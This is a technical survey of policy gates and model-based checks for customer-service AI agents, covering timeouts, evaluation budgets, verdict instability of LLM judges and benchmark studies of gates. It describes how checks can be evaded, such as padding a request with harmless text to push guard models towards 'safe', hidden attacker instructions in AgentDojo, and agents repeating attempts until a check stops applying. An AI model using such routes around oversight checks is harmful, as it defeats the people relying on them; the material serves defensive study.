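Open Policy Agent's *HTTP* reference page lists a default timeout of five seconds for the function. Setting the timeout to zero removes the limit, so a call can wait indefinitely, as in the Python example. The function retries only if the policy enables retries, and it pauses longer after each failed attempt. Each call has its own timeout, so a policy that consults three services in turn can wait fifteen seconds on the default settings. HashiCorp, which makes software for managing servers, offers a policy language with a similar feature. Its requests have a ten-second timeout and one retry by default, so a single call could take about twenty seconds to fail.

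If a policy makes the same request twice while reaching one decision, OPA reuses the first reply, which reduces variation within the evaluation. OPA stores only replies with certain status codes. It never stores replies such as 503, the code for an unavailable service, so a policy that calls twice during a brief fault could see a failure and then a score. A policy can also keep replies from one decision to the next, either for as long as the service's headers permit or for a fixed number of seconds. Setting this to 3,600 seconds would give the shop its one-hour memory of fraud scores, but a thief could take over the account during that hour.

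When a call fails, OPA by default leaves the expression undefined, meaning it has no value. In the policy above, this lets the refund through. If the service is down, `score` is undefined, so `high_risk` is undefined too. Rego treats `not` applied to an undefined expression as true, so `allow` becomes true, even though the first line of the policy sets its default to false. Replacing the last two rules with `allow if score <= 0.8` fixes the problem, because an undefined `score` then leaves `allow` at its default.

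Undefined results can also mislead the program that called OPA. If a policy has no default and none of its rules apply, OPA's web interface reports success but returns no `result` field. The calling program will then let the refund go ahead if it blocks only on `false`, but will block the refund if it requires `true`.

Policy writers can make the failure visible by using a strict mode, which stops the evaluation with an error, or by setting `raise_error` to false, which makes the function return an ordinary reply with status code 0 and a description of the fault. The policy can test for that reply and return its own verdict.

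To replay a decision, engineers need the reply that the policy used. OPA's decision logs record the input and result of each decision. The `nd_builtin_cache` setting, which is off by default, adds the values that functions such as `http.send` returned. An engineer can then rerun the policy with the recorded reply in place of the live call. OPA drops these values from a log entry if the entry exceeds the upload limit.

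### Counting steps instead of seconds

A rule that makes no external call and always terminates can still take too long. Kubernetes, an open-source system for running programs across many machines, lets administrators write rules that each change to the system must pass, such as a limit on the number of copies of a program. An administrator can put the rule in a separate service, called a webhook, but a webhook that times out can make the cluster's control plane unavailable (Kubernetes, 2022). The administrator can instead write the rule in the Common Expression Language (CEL), which Kubernetes evaluates within its own process.

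CEL can loop only over finite lists, so every expression finishes, but three nested loops over a list of 1,000 items take a billion steps. Kubernetes therefore assigns each operation a number of units and stops an evaluation that exceeds its budget. pkg.go.dev's *cel* (2024), the documentation of the code, gives the budget for one expression as 1,000,000 units, which the developers equate with roughly a tenth of a second. All the expressions that apply through one policy binding share a budget of 10,000,000 units, or roughly a second. GitHub's *Apply cost constraints to ValidatingAdmissionPolicy*, the change that introduced these limits, makes a policy fail if it exceeds either one.

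Suppose the refund check needs 80,000 steps. With a budget of 100,000 steps it finishes on every machine, and with a budget of 50,000 it stops at the same step on every machine. If the limit is 100 milliseconds instead, the result depends on the server's load. An idle server that runs 1,000 steps per millisecond finishes the check in 80 milliseconds. Under load, the same server might run only 500 steps per millisecond, so the check would need 160 milliseconds and be cut off.

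A cost budget limits time only if the costs are realistic. In April 2024 the Kubernetes contributor cici37 (2024), in *ValidatingAdmissionPolicy*, reported that the cost estimator for CEL's extended library functions had not been connected to these policies. The tests missed this because they connected the estimator themselves. Changing the costs can also change verdicts, since a policy that used to fit its budget may now exceed it. Replaying a decision therefore requires a record of the budget and the engine version as well as the facts.

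Linux uses a different method for eBPF, a system that runs small programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. A program that hung there could freeze the whole machine. Before the kernel loads an eBPF program, a component called the verifier checks the possible paths through it and rejects the program unless it can show that every path ends and accesses only permitted memory. Early versions allowed no loops. Since 2019 the verifier has accepted loops that it can show are bounded, but it rejects any program that would require it to examine more than a million instructions. Because of the halting problem, the verifier inevitably rejects some harmless programs, but programmers find this out when they submit a program, before it has any decisions to make.

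Other systems have to run code that nobody has verified. A company might let its customers upload checks in any language that compiles to WebAssembly, a portable instruction format whose code runs in isolation from the rest of the machine. Wasmtime, a program that executes WebAssembly, can stop such code in two ways. One is "fuel", an allowance from the host that the code uses up as it executes instructions. Wasmtime's *Interrupting Wasm Execution* describes this method as completely deterministic, meaning that a program given the same fuel stops at the same place unless something else makes it behave differently.

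The other method uses a counter called an epoch, which the host raises at intervals, for example once a second. The running code compares the counter with its limit at the start of each function and each time a loop repeats. *Add epoch-based interruption* (cfallin, 2022) explains that this requires much less work than tracking fuel, and the slowdown is around 10%, according to Wasmtime. But the counter follows the clock, so the stopping point can vary between runs.

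Fuel alone does not make a run repeatable. Wasmtime's *Deterministic Wasm Execution* recommends fuel over epochs but also identifies memory as a source of variation. A request for more memory may succeed on one machine and fail on another, so the guide suggests allocating the maximum before the program starts.

### Text patterns that take too long

Checks often search text using patterns called regular expressions, in which `.` matches any character and `.*` matches zero or more characters. Suppose an engineer writes the pattern `.*.*=.*` to catch the shop's customers who paste instructions such as `limit=5000` into their complaints. The second `.*` is redundant but looks harmless.

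Python's standard engine, like many others, works by backtracking. It tries one way of matching the pattern and, if that fails, returns to its last choice and tries another. Take the text "abc", which contains no "=". The first `.*` takes all three letters, the second takes none, and the engine looks for "=" and fails. The first `.*` then gives up a letter, which the second can take or leave, for two more attempts. When the first takes one letter there are three attempts, and when it takes none there are four. The total is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10, and for n characters it is:

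attempts = (n + 1)(n + 2) / 2

This counts only matches that begin at the first character. An engine that then tries every later starting point makes (n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3) / 6 attempts in all.

| Characters, none of them "=" | Backtracking from the first character | Backtracking from every character | Tracking all positions at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66 | 286 | 20 |
| 100 | 5,151 | 176,851 | 200 |
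| 1,000 | 501,501 | 167,668,501 | 2,000 |

The last column describes RE2, a library from Google, and engines like it. They read the text once and track every position in the pattern that the text so far could have reached. For this pattern, any text without "=" leaves two possible positions, one in each of the first two `.*`. The engine updates both for each character, so text ten times as long takes ten times as many steps. In general, the number of steps is at most proportional to the length of the text times the length of the pattern.

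Some backtracking engines avoid this trap by first checking that the text contains "=", or by trying a pattern that starts with `.*` from only one starting point. These shortcuts do not cover every pattern. With `(x+)+=`, a simple backtracking engine can split a run of n "x" characters into groups in 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways, which is more than 500 million when n is 30. A pattern with the same weakness as `.*.*=.*` caused Cloudflare's outage in July 2019.

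The refund check is especially exposed because the customer writes the text. A customer can stall the check without breaking any rule by sending a long complaint that has no equals sign. A timer may not help, because in standard builds of Python a running match prevents other threads in the same process from executing Python code. A timer in one of those threads cannot act until the match ends.

RE2 keeps its guarantee by omitting some features, including backreferences, which match a repeat of earlier text. OPA uses the Go language's regular expressions, which work the same way as RE2. Cedar has no regular expressions and offers only a wildcard, `*`, for simple comparisons.

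### What the guarantees leave out

None of these languages can determine what a text means. A rule can compare a fraud score with 0.8, but it can't determine whether a complaint is a report of a broken kettle or an attempt to trick the agent. A person or a learned classifier has to decide that and supply the result as a fact. If the language has no network calls, the shop's own code has to fetch the score, so that code still needs a timeout.

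The proofs also apply to the engine, not to the shop's rules. The Cedar permit above still allows a refund to a card that the customer never paid with, because its conditions do not mention the card. AWS's 90-day example has a similar weakness because it reads the order date from the tool call, and AWS notes that the language model supplies a tool call's arguments. If the agent gives a recent date for an old order, Cedar will correctly apply the rule to a false date. Taking the order date from the shop's own database would be safer, just as another AWS example takes the customer tier from a signed login token that the model cannot alter.

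Cedar's simplicity allows some automatic checking of the rules. A tool translates policies into logical formulas, and a solver searches for a request on which two versions give different results. In the tests by Cutler and colleagues, this took 75.1 milliseconds on average. AWS gives the example of a policy that blocks bulk discounts on limited-edition products. Somebody adds a second condition, so that the block applies only to orders above 200 items. The analysis reports that the policy has become more permissive, even though it looks stricter, because an order for 73 limited-edition items used to fail and now passes. The shop could also check whether any refund without a fraud score can pass. The solver will answer reliably, but someone has to think of the question, and only the shop can say which version of a policy it wanted.

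Adding features to a language can weaken this analysis. Standard Cedar policies evaluate only the current request, so they can't detect that an agent has split a $300 refund into three smaller ones. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a newer language, Dogwood, whose rules can use a session's history, for example to keep a running total under a budget. According to InfoQ (2026), evaluation time in Dogwood can depend on the length of that history, and Cedar's analysis tools do not work on rules that use it. AWS gave this as its reason for building a separate language. InfoQ adds that a rule that looks correct for sequential calls can fail when an agent makes several calls at once.

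Dogwood policies can also consult outside sources during an evaluation, including a classifier that scores text for harmful content or attempts to manipulate the agent. This lets a rule depend on what a complaint means. Such a rule gives the same verdict every time only if the classifier returns the same score or the check reuses a recorded score.

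## Experiments on whether model-based checks repeat their verdicts

Suppose a customer writes to the shop, "I bought this for my sister, but she has moved abroad, so please send the money to my new card." No policy rule can tell whether this is an honest request or a thief's story. A model-based check, whose verdict comes from a language model or another learned classifier, can at least consider the message's meaning. Such checks can be accurate. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 systems that screen text for harmful content or attempts to manipulate a model. The best caught 93–96% of the harmful content with few false alarms, although the test left out borderline requests.

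These figures are error rates, which compare verdicts with the right answers, so the shop can't use them to tell whether a check would give the same verdict twice. A check that allows everything always repeats its verdict but catches no fraud. Two runs could also each be wrong on a different 50 of the same 1,000 refunds, so that 100 verdicts change while the error rate stays at 5%. Waibl and colleagues repeated their content moderation tests five times and published a 95% interval for every rate. These intervals show how precisely they measured each rate, not how many individual verdicts changed between runs.

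### Why temperature zero is not enough

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a score for every possible next token, and the software around it usually picks one at random, favouring high scores. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the software takes the token with the highest score, so the same input should always produce the same output.

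In practice it often doesn't, partly because of rounding. Computers store fractional numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of an addition can depend on its order. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and computes the score for "deny" by adding 0.4, 1,000 and −1,000:

(0.4 + 1,000) − 1,000 = 1,000 − 1,000 = 0

0.4 + (1,000 − 1,000) = 0.4 + 0 = 0.4

In the first line, 1,000.4 has too many digits, so the computer rounds it to 1,000 and loses the 0.4. If the score for "allow" is 0.2, the check allows the refund with the first order and denies it with the second. Real processors keep more digits, so the differences are usually tiny and matter only when two tokens are almost tied. But once one token differs, all the tokens after it can differ too.

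*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines published in September 2025, explains why the order of the additions changes. A server processes requests from many customers together in a batch, and the software divides up the additions differently depending on the batch's size. The refund check's verdict can therefore depend on how many other customers are using the same server, which the shop can neither see nor record. Many engineers had blamed the graphics processors (GPUs) that run the models, because their many cores can finish in an unpredictable order, but a GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication on the same data gives exactly the same result each time.

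Thinking Machines gave the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City". A check that returns a single word therefore has fewer chances to diverge than one that writes a long explanation before its verdict.

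The company's fix is "batch-invariant" software, which adds numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. For example, to combine 1,000 values, ordinary software might split them into four groups of 250, or into a different number of groups if the server is busier. The batch-invariant version always splits them into three groups of 256 and one of 232. With this software, all 1,000 texts were identical.

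The fix made the model slower. On one GPU, a smaller model took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved one. Thinking Machines had not optimised the fix much. The shop could use batch-invariant software only if it controlled the server. It would also have to record the GPU type and library versions for replay, because a different GPU or library version may still add numbers in a different order.

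### How often verdicts flip

Most companies use a model on somebody else's server. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, tested four such models on Google's cloud platform as judges that decide which of two answers to a question is better. Each judge ran at temperature zero, pinned to one version, and made every comparison ten times. The flip rate is the probability that two runs of the same comparison disagree:

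| Judge | Flip rate on Arena-Hard (5,000 comparisons) | Flip rate on AlpacaEval 2 (8,050 comparisons) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% |

The flips were concentrated in a minority of comparisons. On Arena-Hard, Gemini gave the same verdict all ten times in 87.5% of comparisons. In the remaining 12.5%, two runs of the same comparison disagreed 39.6% of the time. An engineer who tests a check only on obvious cases will therefore see almost no variation.

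Ayyagari also found that the noise largely averaged out over a whole benchmark, and no model's overall win or loss against the reference changed between runs. That helps a leaderboard, which adds up hundreds of verdicts, but a refund check acts on each verdict separately. The rates may not apply to checks that choose between allow and deny, or to other cloud platforms. They may also be too low, because the platform might have returned stored answers to some repeated requests.

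In one of Ayyagari's early tests, about 24% of Gemini's replies contained no readable verdict, mostly because the model repeated itself until it reached the length limit. Ayyagari had set the model's reasoning allowance to the minimum, which probably contributed. Forcing the judges to fill in a fixed form raised the share of valid verdicts to at least 99.8%. An enforcement point still needs a default decision for any reply without a valid verdict.

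Random sampling makes verdicts vary much more. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, gave two small OpenAI models 29 pairs of similarly good answers, 50 times each. At temperature 1, an average of 13.3% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and 13.9% of GPT-4.1-mini's differed from the model's majority verdict on the same pair. At temperature zero, with ten repeats, the figures fell to 2.8% and 7.9%. These rates are not directly comparable with Ayyagari's, because if 10% of runs differ from the majority, two runs disagree 18% of the time, by the same formula used for timeouts, 2q(1 − q). Yagubyan also randomized the order of the two answers, so some of the variation comes from the order.

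The order in which a model sees two answers can greatly affect its verdict. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested four small models with public weights on 100 comparisons. Repeating the comparisons changed no verdicts, but swapping the two answers changed between 19 and 47 of the 100, depending on the model. A check can therefore give the same verdict every time on identical inputs and still change it when an irrelevant detail changes.

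Two studies examined guard models that write out their reasoning before classifying a request or reply as safe or unsafe. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), two independently sampled chains of reasoning led to different verdicts on 2.5% of text inputs. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026), sampling the reasoning again changed the majority verdict on about 5% of inputs. Both papers conclude that the guard's verdict is largely fixed before it writes the reasoning, and that a guard that returns only a label does about as well at roughly a hundredth of the cost or time. A label-only guard also avoids the variation that comes from sampling the reasoning.

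*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested whether models themselves refuse harmful requests consistently. Larsen sent 876 such requests to four small models, five times each at temperature zero. Between 4.9% and 12% of requests got different responses (refusal, partial help or full help), though some of these differences came from the model that labelled the responses. Across all the temperatures tested, 89.3% of requests about copyright got highly unstable responses, while none about self-harm did. Larsen suggests that responses vary when it is unclear whether a request is harmful. If the same holds for refunds, decisions will be least repeatable for the complaints that most need careful judgment.

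### Rewording and silent updates

Rewording the instructions to a check can change its verdict. Yagubyan tried two sets of instructions with the same meaning on ten questions and two judges, and the majority verdict changed in five of the 20 cases. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) reports a smaller effect. Two moderation models received progressively more detailed versions of a policy. One gave the same verdict throughout on 95% of a random sample of posts, and the other on 96%. The two results are compatible because Yagubyan deliberately chose close comparisons, whereas a random sample contains many easy cases.

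Extra text can also change a verdict. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025), adding harmless Wikipedia articles to a request pushed guard models towards "safe". This reduced false alarms but also made the models miss some harmful requests. A fraudster might be able to exploit this by surrounding a dishonest complaint with paragraphs about kettles. The shop can make that harder by giving the check only the fields it needs and limiting their length.

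Even if the wording stays the same, the provider may change the model. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared old and new versions of models that grade essays. All five updates changed how severely the models graded. Claude Sonnet's agreement with the reference scores improved with one update and worsened with the next. According to *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), moderation by hosted models can also change without public documentation.

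Naming a dated version does not entirely prevent this. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment in which a version of GPT-4o dated August 2024 evaluated another agent's work. The evaluator strongly affected the agent's preferences in May 2026, but in June the effect was exactly zero in all eight repeats. The researchers consider a silent update the only plausible explanation, but they did not observe one directly, and this is a single case.

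*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that a Claude model's behaviour changed even though Anthropic documents the model's identifier as a fixed version. In June the model reasoned before 59% of its answers. When the researchers later tried to recover that behaviour, it reasoned before every answer. They point out that fixed weights do not guarantee fixed behaviour, because customers cannot pin the software that serves the model.

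### Pinned versions and stored verdicts

Pinning is still worth doing because it stops the model from changing versions without the shop's knowledge. But a provider can withdraw the old version. Ayyagari planned to compare two versions of Gemini Pro but had to give up when the older one disappeared from the platform during the study. The shop will eventually have to change models, so it needs a way to find out which verdicts will change.

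*RADE* (2026) suggests a simple measure, the share of requests on which the old and new versions choose different outcomes:

D = P(old verdict ≠ new verdict)

If the shop reruns 1,000 stored refunds and 80 verdicts change, D is 8%, and an engineer can look at those 80. Some of the changes may not come from the update, because a check with a flip rate of 5% would change about 50 of 1,000 verdicts on a second run of the same version. The shop should therefore run the old version twice first to measure how much its verdicts already vary. A low D doesn't show that either version is right, so the shop also needs a set of refunds with known correct verdicts. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) describes a production system whose operators make this kind of check, comparing the model's labels with those of human experts before launch and periodically afterward with new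 examples.

A check can repeat its verdicts even if the model is highly random, as long as it stores them. It saves each verdict along with the inputs, the model version and the instructions, and returns the saved verdict if exactly the same request comes back. This stops an agent from getting a refund through by sending the same request again.

A verdict stored under the exact text of a request gives no protection if the agent changes a comma and the check treats the result as a new request. The shop can prevent this by storing the verdict under the order number, but then a customer who adds real evidence, such as a photograph of the broken kettle, gets the old verdict too. Storing verdicts also preserves mistakes, because if the first run happened to allow a refund that the model usually denies, every later request for that refund gets "allow".

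### Majority votes

Another remedy is to run the model several times and take the majority verdict. Suppose one run denies a particular refund with probability p = 0.8, and the runs are independent. A majority of three denies it if all three runs do or exactly two do:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

The vote denies the refund 89.6% of the time, so the verdict still varies, but less. Two single runs disagree 32% of the time, and two votes of three disagree 18.6% of the time. Larger votes help further, unless the model is close to undecided:

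| Runs per vote | Denies, if one run denies 80% of the time | Two such votes disagree | Denies, if one run denies 55% of the time | Two such votes disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 32.0% | 55.0% | 49.5% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 18.6% | 57.5% | 48.9% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 10.9% | 59.3% | 48.3% |
| 11 | 98.8% | 2.3% | 63.3% | 46.5% |

In Yagubyan's measurements, a vote of 11 runs was enough, on average, to match the majority of all 50 runs with 95% probability. For the 15 questions with the most variable verdicts, even 50 runs were not enough.

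Voting makes the model's most common verdict more common, whether or not it is correct. If the customer in the example is honest, a vote of three raises the chance of a wrong denial from 80% to 89.6%. Voting also requires more external calls, which raises the chance that one times out, so the check needs a rule for when a run returns no verdict. It should settle the verdict as soon as two runs agree, instead of waiting for the third.

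### Thresholds and a middle band

A vote estimates how likely the model is to say "deny", but some models can report that probability directly. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes a guard whose first token is always "safe" or "unsafe". The software reads the model's scores for the two words, z(safe) and z(unsafe), and converts them into a probability:

p(unsafe) = exp(z(unsafe)) / (exp(z(safe)) + exp(z(unsafe)))

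The verdict is "unsafe" if p(unsafe) is at least some threshold τ. If the scores are 1.0 for "safe" and 2.4 for "unsafe", p(unsafe) is 0.802. A guard that sampled its answer at temperature 1 would return "unsafe" about 80% of the time. A guard that uses a threshold of 0.5 needs only one run and returns "unsafe" every time, because a rounding error will not move 0.802 to 0.5.

Some variation remains, however. If τ is 0.8 and a rounding error lowers the second score from 2.4 to 2.38, the probability falls to 0.799 and the verdict flips. Any single threshold has this problem with inputs whose probability is close to it. The number also may not be a true probability, since a model can output 0.8 for a group of refunds of which only half are fraudulent. Engineers should therefore choose the threshold using refunds they already know to be fraudulent or legitimate.

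A middle band sends inputs near the threshold to a person. For example, the shop might allow refunds with a score below 0.6, deny those above 0.8 and ask a person about the rest. If the scores for the same refund never differ by more than 0.2 between runs, the check can't return "allow" in one run and "deny" in another. The verdict can still change between "allow" and "ask", or between "ask" and "deny", but then a person decides in one of the two runs.

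Sending cases to a person takes that person's time. Gemini gave inconsistent verdicts on 12.5% of Ayyagari's Arena-Hard comparisons, so a band that caught exactly those cases would send one in eight to a person, and a real band would also catch some with consistent verdicts. Yagubyan cites earlier studies in which human evaluators agreed on 81% and 66% of comparisons. Because people can disagree too, the shop should also store the person's verdict.

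*Think Before You Act* (2026), by IBM researchers and colleagues, describes JevAct, a system that combines ordinary rules with a threshold on a model's probabilities. Before an agent changes a booking, code checks the dates, amounts and other facts in the records. A model then answers yes-or-no questions about the conversation, such as whether the user asked for the cancellation. The system treats an answer as "no" only if the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.05 or less, so an uncertain answer lets the action pass. After two rejections, the agent's next attempt goes through without a check. An operator who wanted the system to fail closed would send both cases to a person.

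In a test on 50 airline tasks, a GPT-4.1 agent completed 50% without JevAct, 57.1% with only the model's questions, 68% with only the code, and 72% with both. Each setting ran once, and the difference between 68% and 72% is two tasks. These are task completion rates, so they don't measure how often the check was wrong or changed its verdict. But they suggest that code should handle whatever can be decided from the records, which leaves fewer questions where the model's verdict could change.

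The researchers also examined 101 incorrect actions from their development data and found that 42 of them broke no rule and failed no question. The questions described the airline's policy, and an action can comply with the policy without being what the user asked for. A repeatable check built from the same questions would have allowed all 42 every time.

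## Experiments with gates and stalled calls in working agents

In the JevAct test, most of the improvement came from ordinary code that compared each proposed action with the records. Researchers call this kind of deterministic check a gate when it is placed in front of an agent's tools. Several groups published experiments in 2026 on how gates affect an agent's work, and others studied what happens when a call stalls or a model slows down.

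### How a refusal can raise task success

Three of the gate experiments use τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer service conversations. One language model plays the customer and another plays the agent, whose prompt contains the company's policy. In the airline tasks, the tools carry out any well-formed request, even one that the policy forbids. The benchmark compares the final database with the correct one, so an agent that wrongly cancels a ticket fails the task even though no tool reports an error.

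Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, found that 78% of the failures of GPT-4o-mini, a small model, on the airline tasks were silent in this way. They wrote four gates for the model. One blocks cancellations that the fare rules do not permit, one checks for wrong baggage charges, one blocks changes to the number of passengers, and one blocks changes to a record that the agent has not read. Each gate reads the proposed call and the database, then either allows the call or blocks it and sends the model the reason.

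The researchers ran each of the 50 tasks five times without the gates and five times with them. The agent succeeded in 74 of 250 runs (29.6%) without gates and in 105 (42.0%) with them. The number of tasks it completed in all five runs rose from 4 to 13. In a second experiment, with 15 new runs per task, the agent succeeded in 30.8% of runs without gates and 43.1% with them.

Refusing a call helped in one task, where the customer gives a false booking time to get a cancellation that the policy does not allow. Agents completed this task in at most one of 16 runs without the gates and in all 16 with them, because the cancellation gate relies on the database rather than on what the customer says.

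If the gates caused the improvement, it should appear mainly in tasks where they refused something. At least one gate refused a call in 26 of the 50 tasks, and success in those tasks rose by 19.2 percentage points. In the other 24 it rose by 5.0 points, which could be chance. Weighting the two groups by size gives the overall gain:

(26/50) × 19.2 + (24/50) × 5.0 ≈ 12.4

About four fifths of the gain comes from tasks where a gate acted, and nearly all of it depends on one gate. Across several sets of runs, the cancellation gate blocked 161 calls, none of which were part of the correct solution, but 40 of the 42 calls blocked by the baggage gate were. Reddy and colleagues found this fault by comparing refusals with known correct actions, and a shop could test its own gates the same way using old refunds.

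An agent can still fail a task after a gate correctly refuses a call. In one case, a gate repeatedly blocked the agent, which never found a permitted alternative and failed all five runs. Gates also add little where the tools enforce the rules themselves. On eight retail tasks whose tools reject many forbidden calls with an error, the agent succeeded in 40 of 64 runs without gates and 37 with them. The difference could be due to chance, but a bug in one gate had blocked corrected retries that the tool would have accepted.

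The gain depends heavily on the choice of tasks. It was 30 points on eight airline tasks picked because they provoke many violations. On the full set, a stronger model, GPT-5.2, improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but Reddy and colleagues did not repeat that experiment. They also tested the gates on the same tasks throughout. Some of the gain may come from the reasons given with refusals, which hint at what the model should do next.

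If one of these gates crashes, the system records the error and lets the call through. The researchers chose this fail-open design so that a faulty gate would not block legitimate calls. If the refund agent used the same design, it would pay out money whenever the check crashed.

### Compiling a written policy into rules

Writing gates by hand takes an engineer's time. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a compiler that produces them from a policy document. A language model reads the clauses five times, each time proposing rules that use a fixed list of conditions. Ordinary code repairs or rejects faulty proposals, and the compiler keeps the rules supported by a majority of the readings. The model is not used after that, so the gates' verdicts are deterministic even though the compilation is not.

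Some proposals would have stopped the agent altogether. A retail clause requires the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocks every tool until the customer is authenticated, including the two lookup tools that perform the authentication. The gate would return each verdict within microseconds, but no conversation would get past the first step. The compiler repairs the rule by exempting those two tools. But it checks rules one at a time, so it can miss a pair of rules that each block the tool the other needs.

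Structural defects, such as reading a value that the tool does not accept, appeared in 29 of the 79 airline proposals and 7 of the 53 retail proposals. After the compiler repaired or rejected the defective ones and merged duplicates, 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained.

Other errors show up only in use. One clause for a telephone company's agent requires it to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The compiler turned this into a rule that forbids payment requests while a bill is overdue, which is the only time the agent should send them. Yu and colleagues replayed the rule on recorded conversations, which takes no new model calls, and found that it would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs.

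The form of a rule also determines what happens when a fact is missing. A precondition such as "block until the customer has confirmed" blocks the call, while a prohibition such as "block if the ticket is basic economy" lets it through, as the badly written Cedar policy did when the fraud score was missing. The compiler therefore gives priority to preconditions for clauses about confirmation and authorization.

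Yu and colleagues tested the rules with a 26-billion-parameter open model as the agent. They checked the agent's database changes against a separate set of handwritten rules, so that the gate was not judged by its own rules. The share of changes that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% on the airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% on the retail tasks.

The violation rates without a gate depend on how one reads the policy. If a single "yes" from the customer may cover several changes announced together, the airline rate is 36.8%. With the gate, the airline agent made 116 changes, down from 353. On the retail tasks, the agent made almost as many changes as before, and 26 of the 40 remaining violations were of clauses for which the compiler had produced no rule.

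Airline task success rose from 39.2% to 47.6% and retail task success fell from 52.4% to 50.2%, but either change could be due to chance. The airline improvement was statistically significant when the researchers measured the probability of succeeding in two, three or four runs of the same task, so the evidence for better consistency is stronger than the evidence for higher average success.

### How long a verdict takes

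Yu and colleagues also built a model-based check for comparison, following the published design of a system called PolicyGuard. Before each change to the database, a language model reads the whole conversation and decides whether the change complies with the policy. The airline results were:

| | No check | Compiled gate | Model-based check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average task success | 39.2% | 47.6% | 47.2% |
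| Tasks completed in all five runs | 20.0% | 32.0% | 38.0% |
| Average time per conversation | 20.1 s | 21.3 s | 37.1 s |
| Model calls by the check in 250 conversations | 0 | 0 | 347 |

The differences in task success between the two checks are not statistically significant, but 50 tasks are too few to show that the checks are equally good. For tasks completed in all five runs, the 95% interval for the difference extends from 6 points in the gate's favour to 18 points in the model's.

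The difference in time is much larger. Conversations took 74% longer with the model-based check than with the gate, an average of 15.8 extra seconds. If the model calls account for all the extra time, each one took about 15.8 × 250 / 347 = 11.4 seconds, nearly three times the shop's four-second deadline. The gate took an average of 3 microseconds per decision over 1,801 replayed calls. The results of the model-based check also depended on the model. With one the researchers ran on their own machine, the agent completed only 16% of tasks in all five runs.

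In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) measured a gate that served many agents at once. Their system, FORGE, records which messages and tool results may have influenced an action, then applies rules to that record. For example, a rule can block an email to an outsider if the agent has read both a secret file and an untrusted document. The rules are written in Datalog, a language whose queries always finish on a finite set of facts, but policy writers can add calls to outside code, which are not guaranteed to finish.

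With 32 agents running at once, the median FORGE decision took 0.19 milliseconds as measured on the server and 0.72 milliseconds as measured by the agent's program. *AgentWall* (Aravind, 2026) reports that a gate on a developer's own computer took 0.198 milliseconds on average and 0.745 milliseconds at most, in a test of only 14 cases.

AgentWall returned the expected verdict in 13 of the 14 cases. In the other, a command to delete a folder of temporary files should have gone to a person for approval, but the gate denied it because a rule against deleting the whole disk matched any path that began with "/". The error was on the cautious side, but a prefix match in a list of permitted actions could just as easily allow too much.

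Averages and medians are a poor guide to whether a check will meet its deadline, because that depends on the slowest calls. These figures, like Cedar's, also leave out the time spent fetching outside facts such as a fraud score. FORGE itself could stall before it applies the rules, because it waits until its record of events is up to date, and the published algorithm sets no time limit on that wait.

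### What happens after a refusal

A refusal can add far more time to a run than the check takes to decide, because the model has to read the refusal and try something else. Palumbo and colleagues saw this in a system of several agents that searches US drug label records. A gate enforced a rule that agents must register for access in each new session. The agents typically tried without registering, were refused, registered and tried again. The average run went from 59.4 seconds without the gate to 67.3 seconds with it. The gate reduced unauthorized accesses from 40 in 15 runs to none, and the system still answered correctly every time.

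The extra time was small on τ²-bench, where the researchers tested three models. The average airline conversation went from 67.1 to 70.7 seconds, and its model costs rose from 25.7 to 26.6 cents. Retail conversations took about as long as before.

With the gate, average success on the airline tasks rose from 74.7% to 81.5%. The gate refused at least one action in 33 of the 150 combinations of task and model, and success in those rose by 31.1 points. They account for the overall gain, since 33/150 × 31.1 is about 6.8 points. Retail success rose only from 86.3% to 87.4%. On the airline tasks, models that did better without the gate gained less from it. GPT-5.2 rose from 63.0% to 77.5%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 82.5% to 81.0%. A gate should therefore prevent violations by a very capable agent, but may not help it complete more tasks.

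Gates can reduce task success much more when legitimate requests look like attacks. AgentDojo is a benchmark that hides an attacker's instructions in the documents and messages an agent reads. On its banking tasks, the compiled rules of Yu and colleagues cut the rate of successful attacks from 46.5% to zero. Without an attack, task success fell from 79.2% to 70.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. In one task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and only the bill gives the payee's account number. The gate blocks the payment because its rule allows only accounts that the user has named or dealt with before.

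In AgentDojo's other groups of tasks, the loss reached 76 points. Across the whole benchmark, Palumbo and colleagues' rules reduced successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%, but they also reduced success on tasks without an attack from 83.7% to 62.5%. A stricter policy lowered success on those tasks to 33.2%. The refund agent would have the same difficulty with the customer who wants the money sent to a new card.

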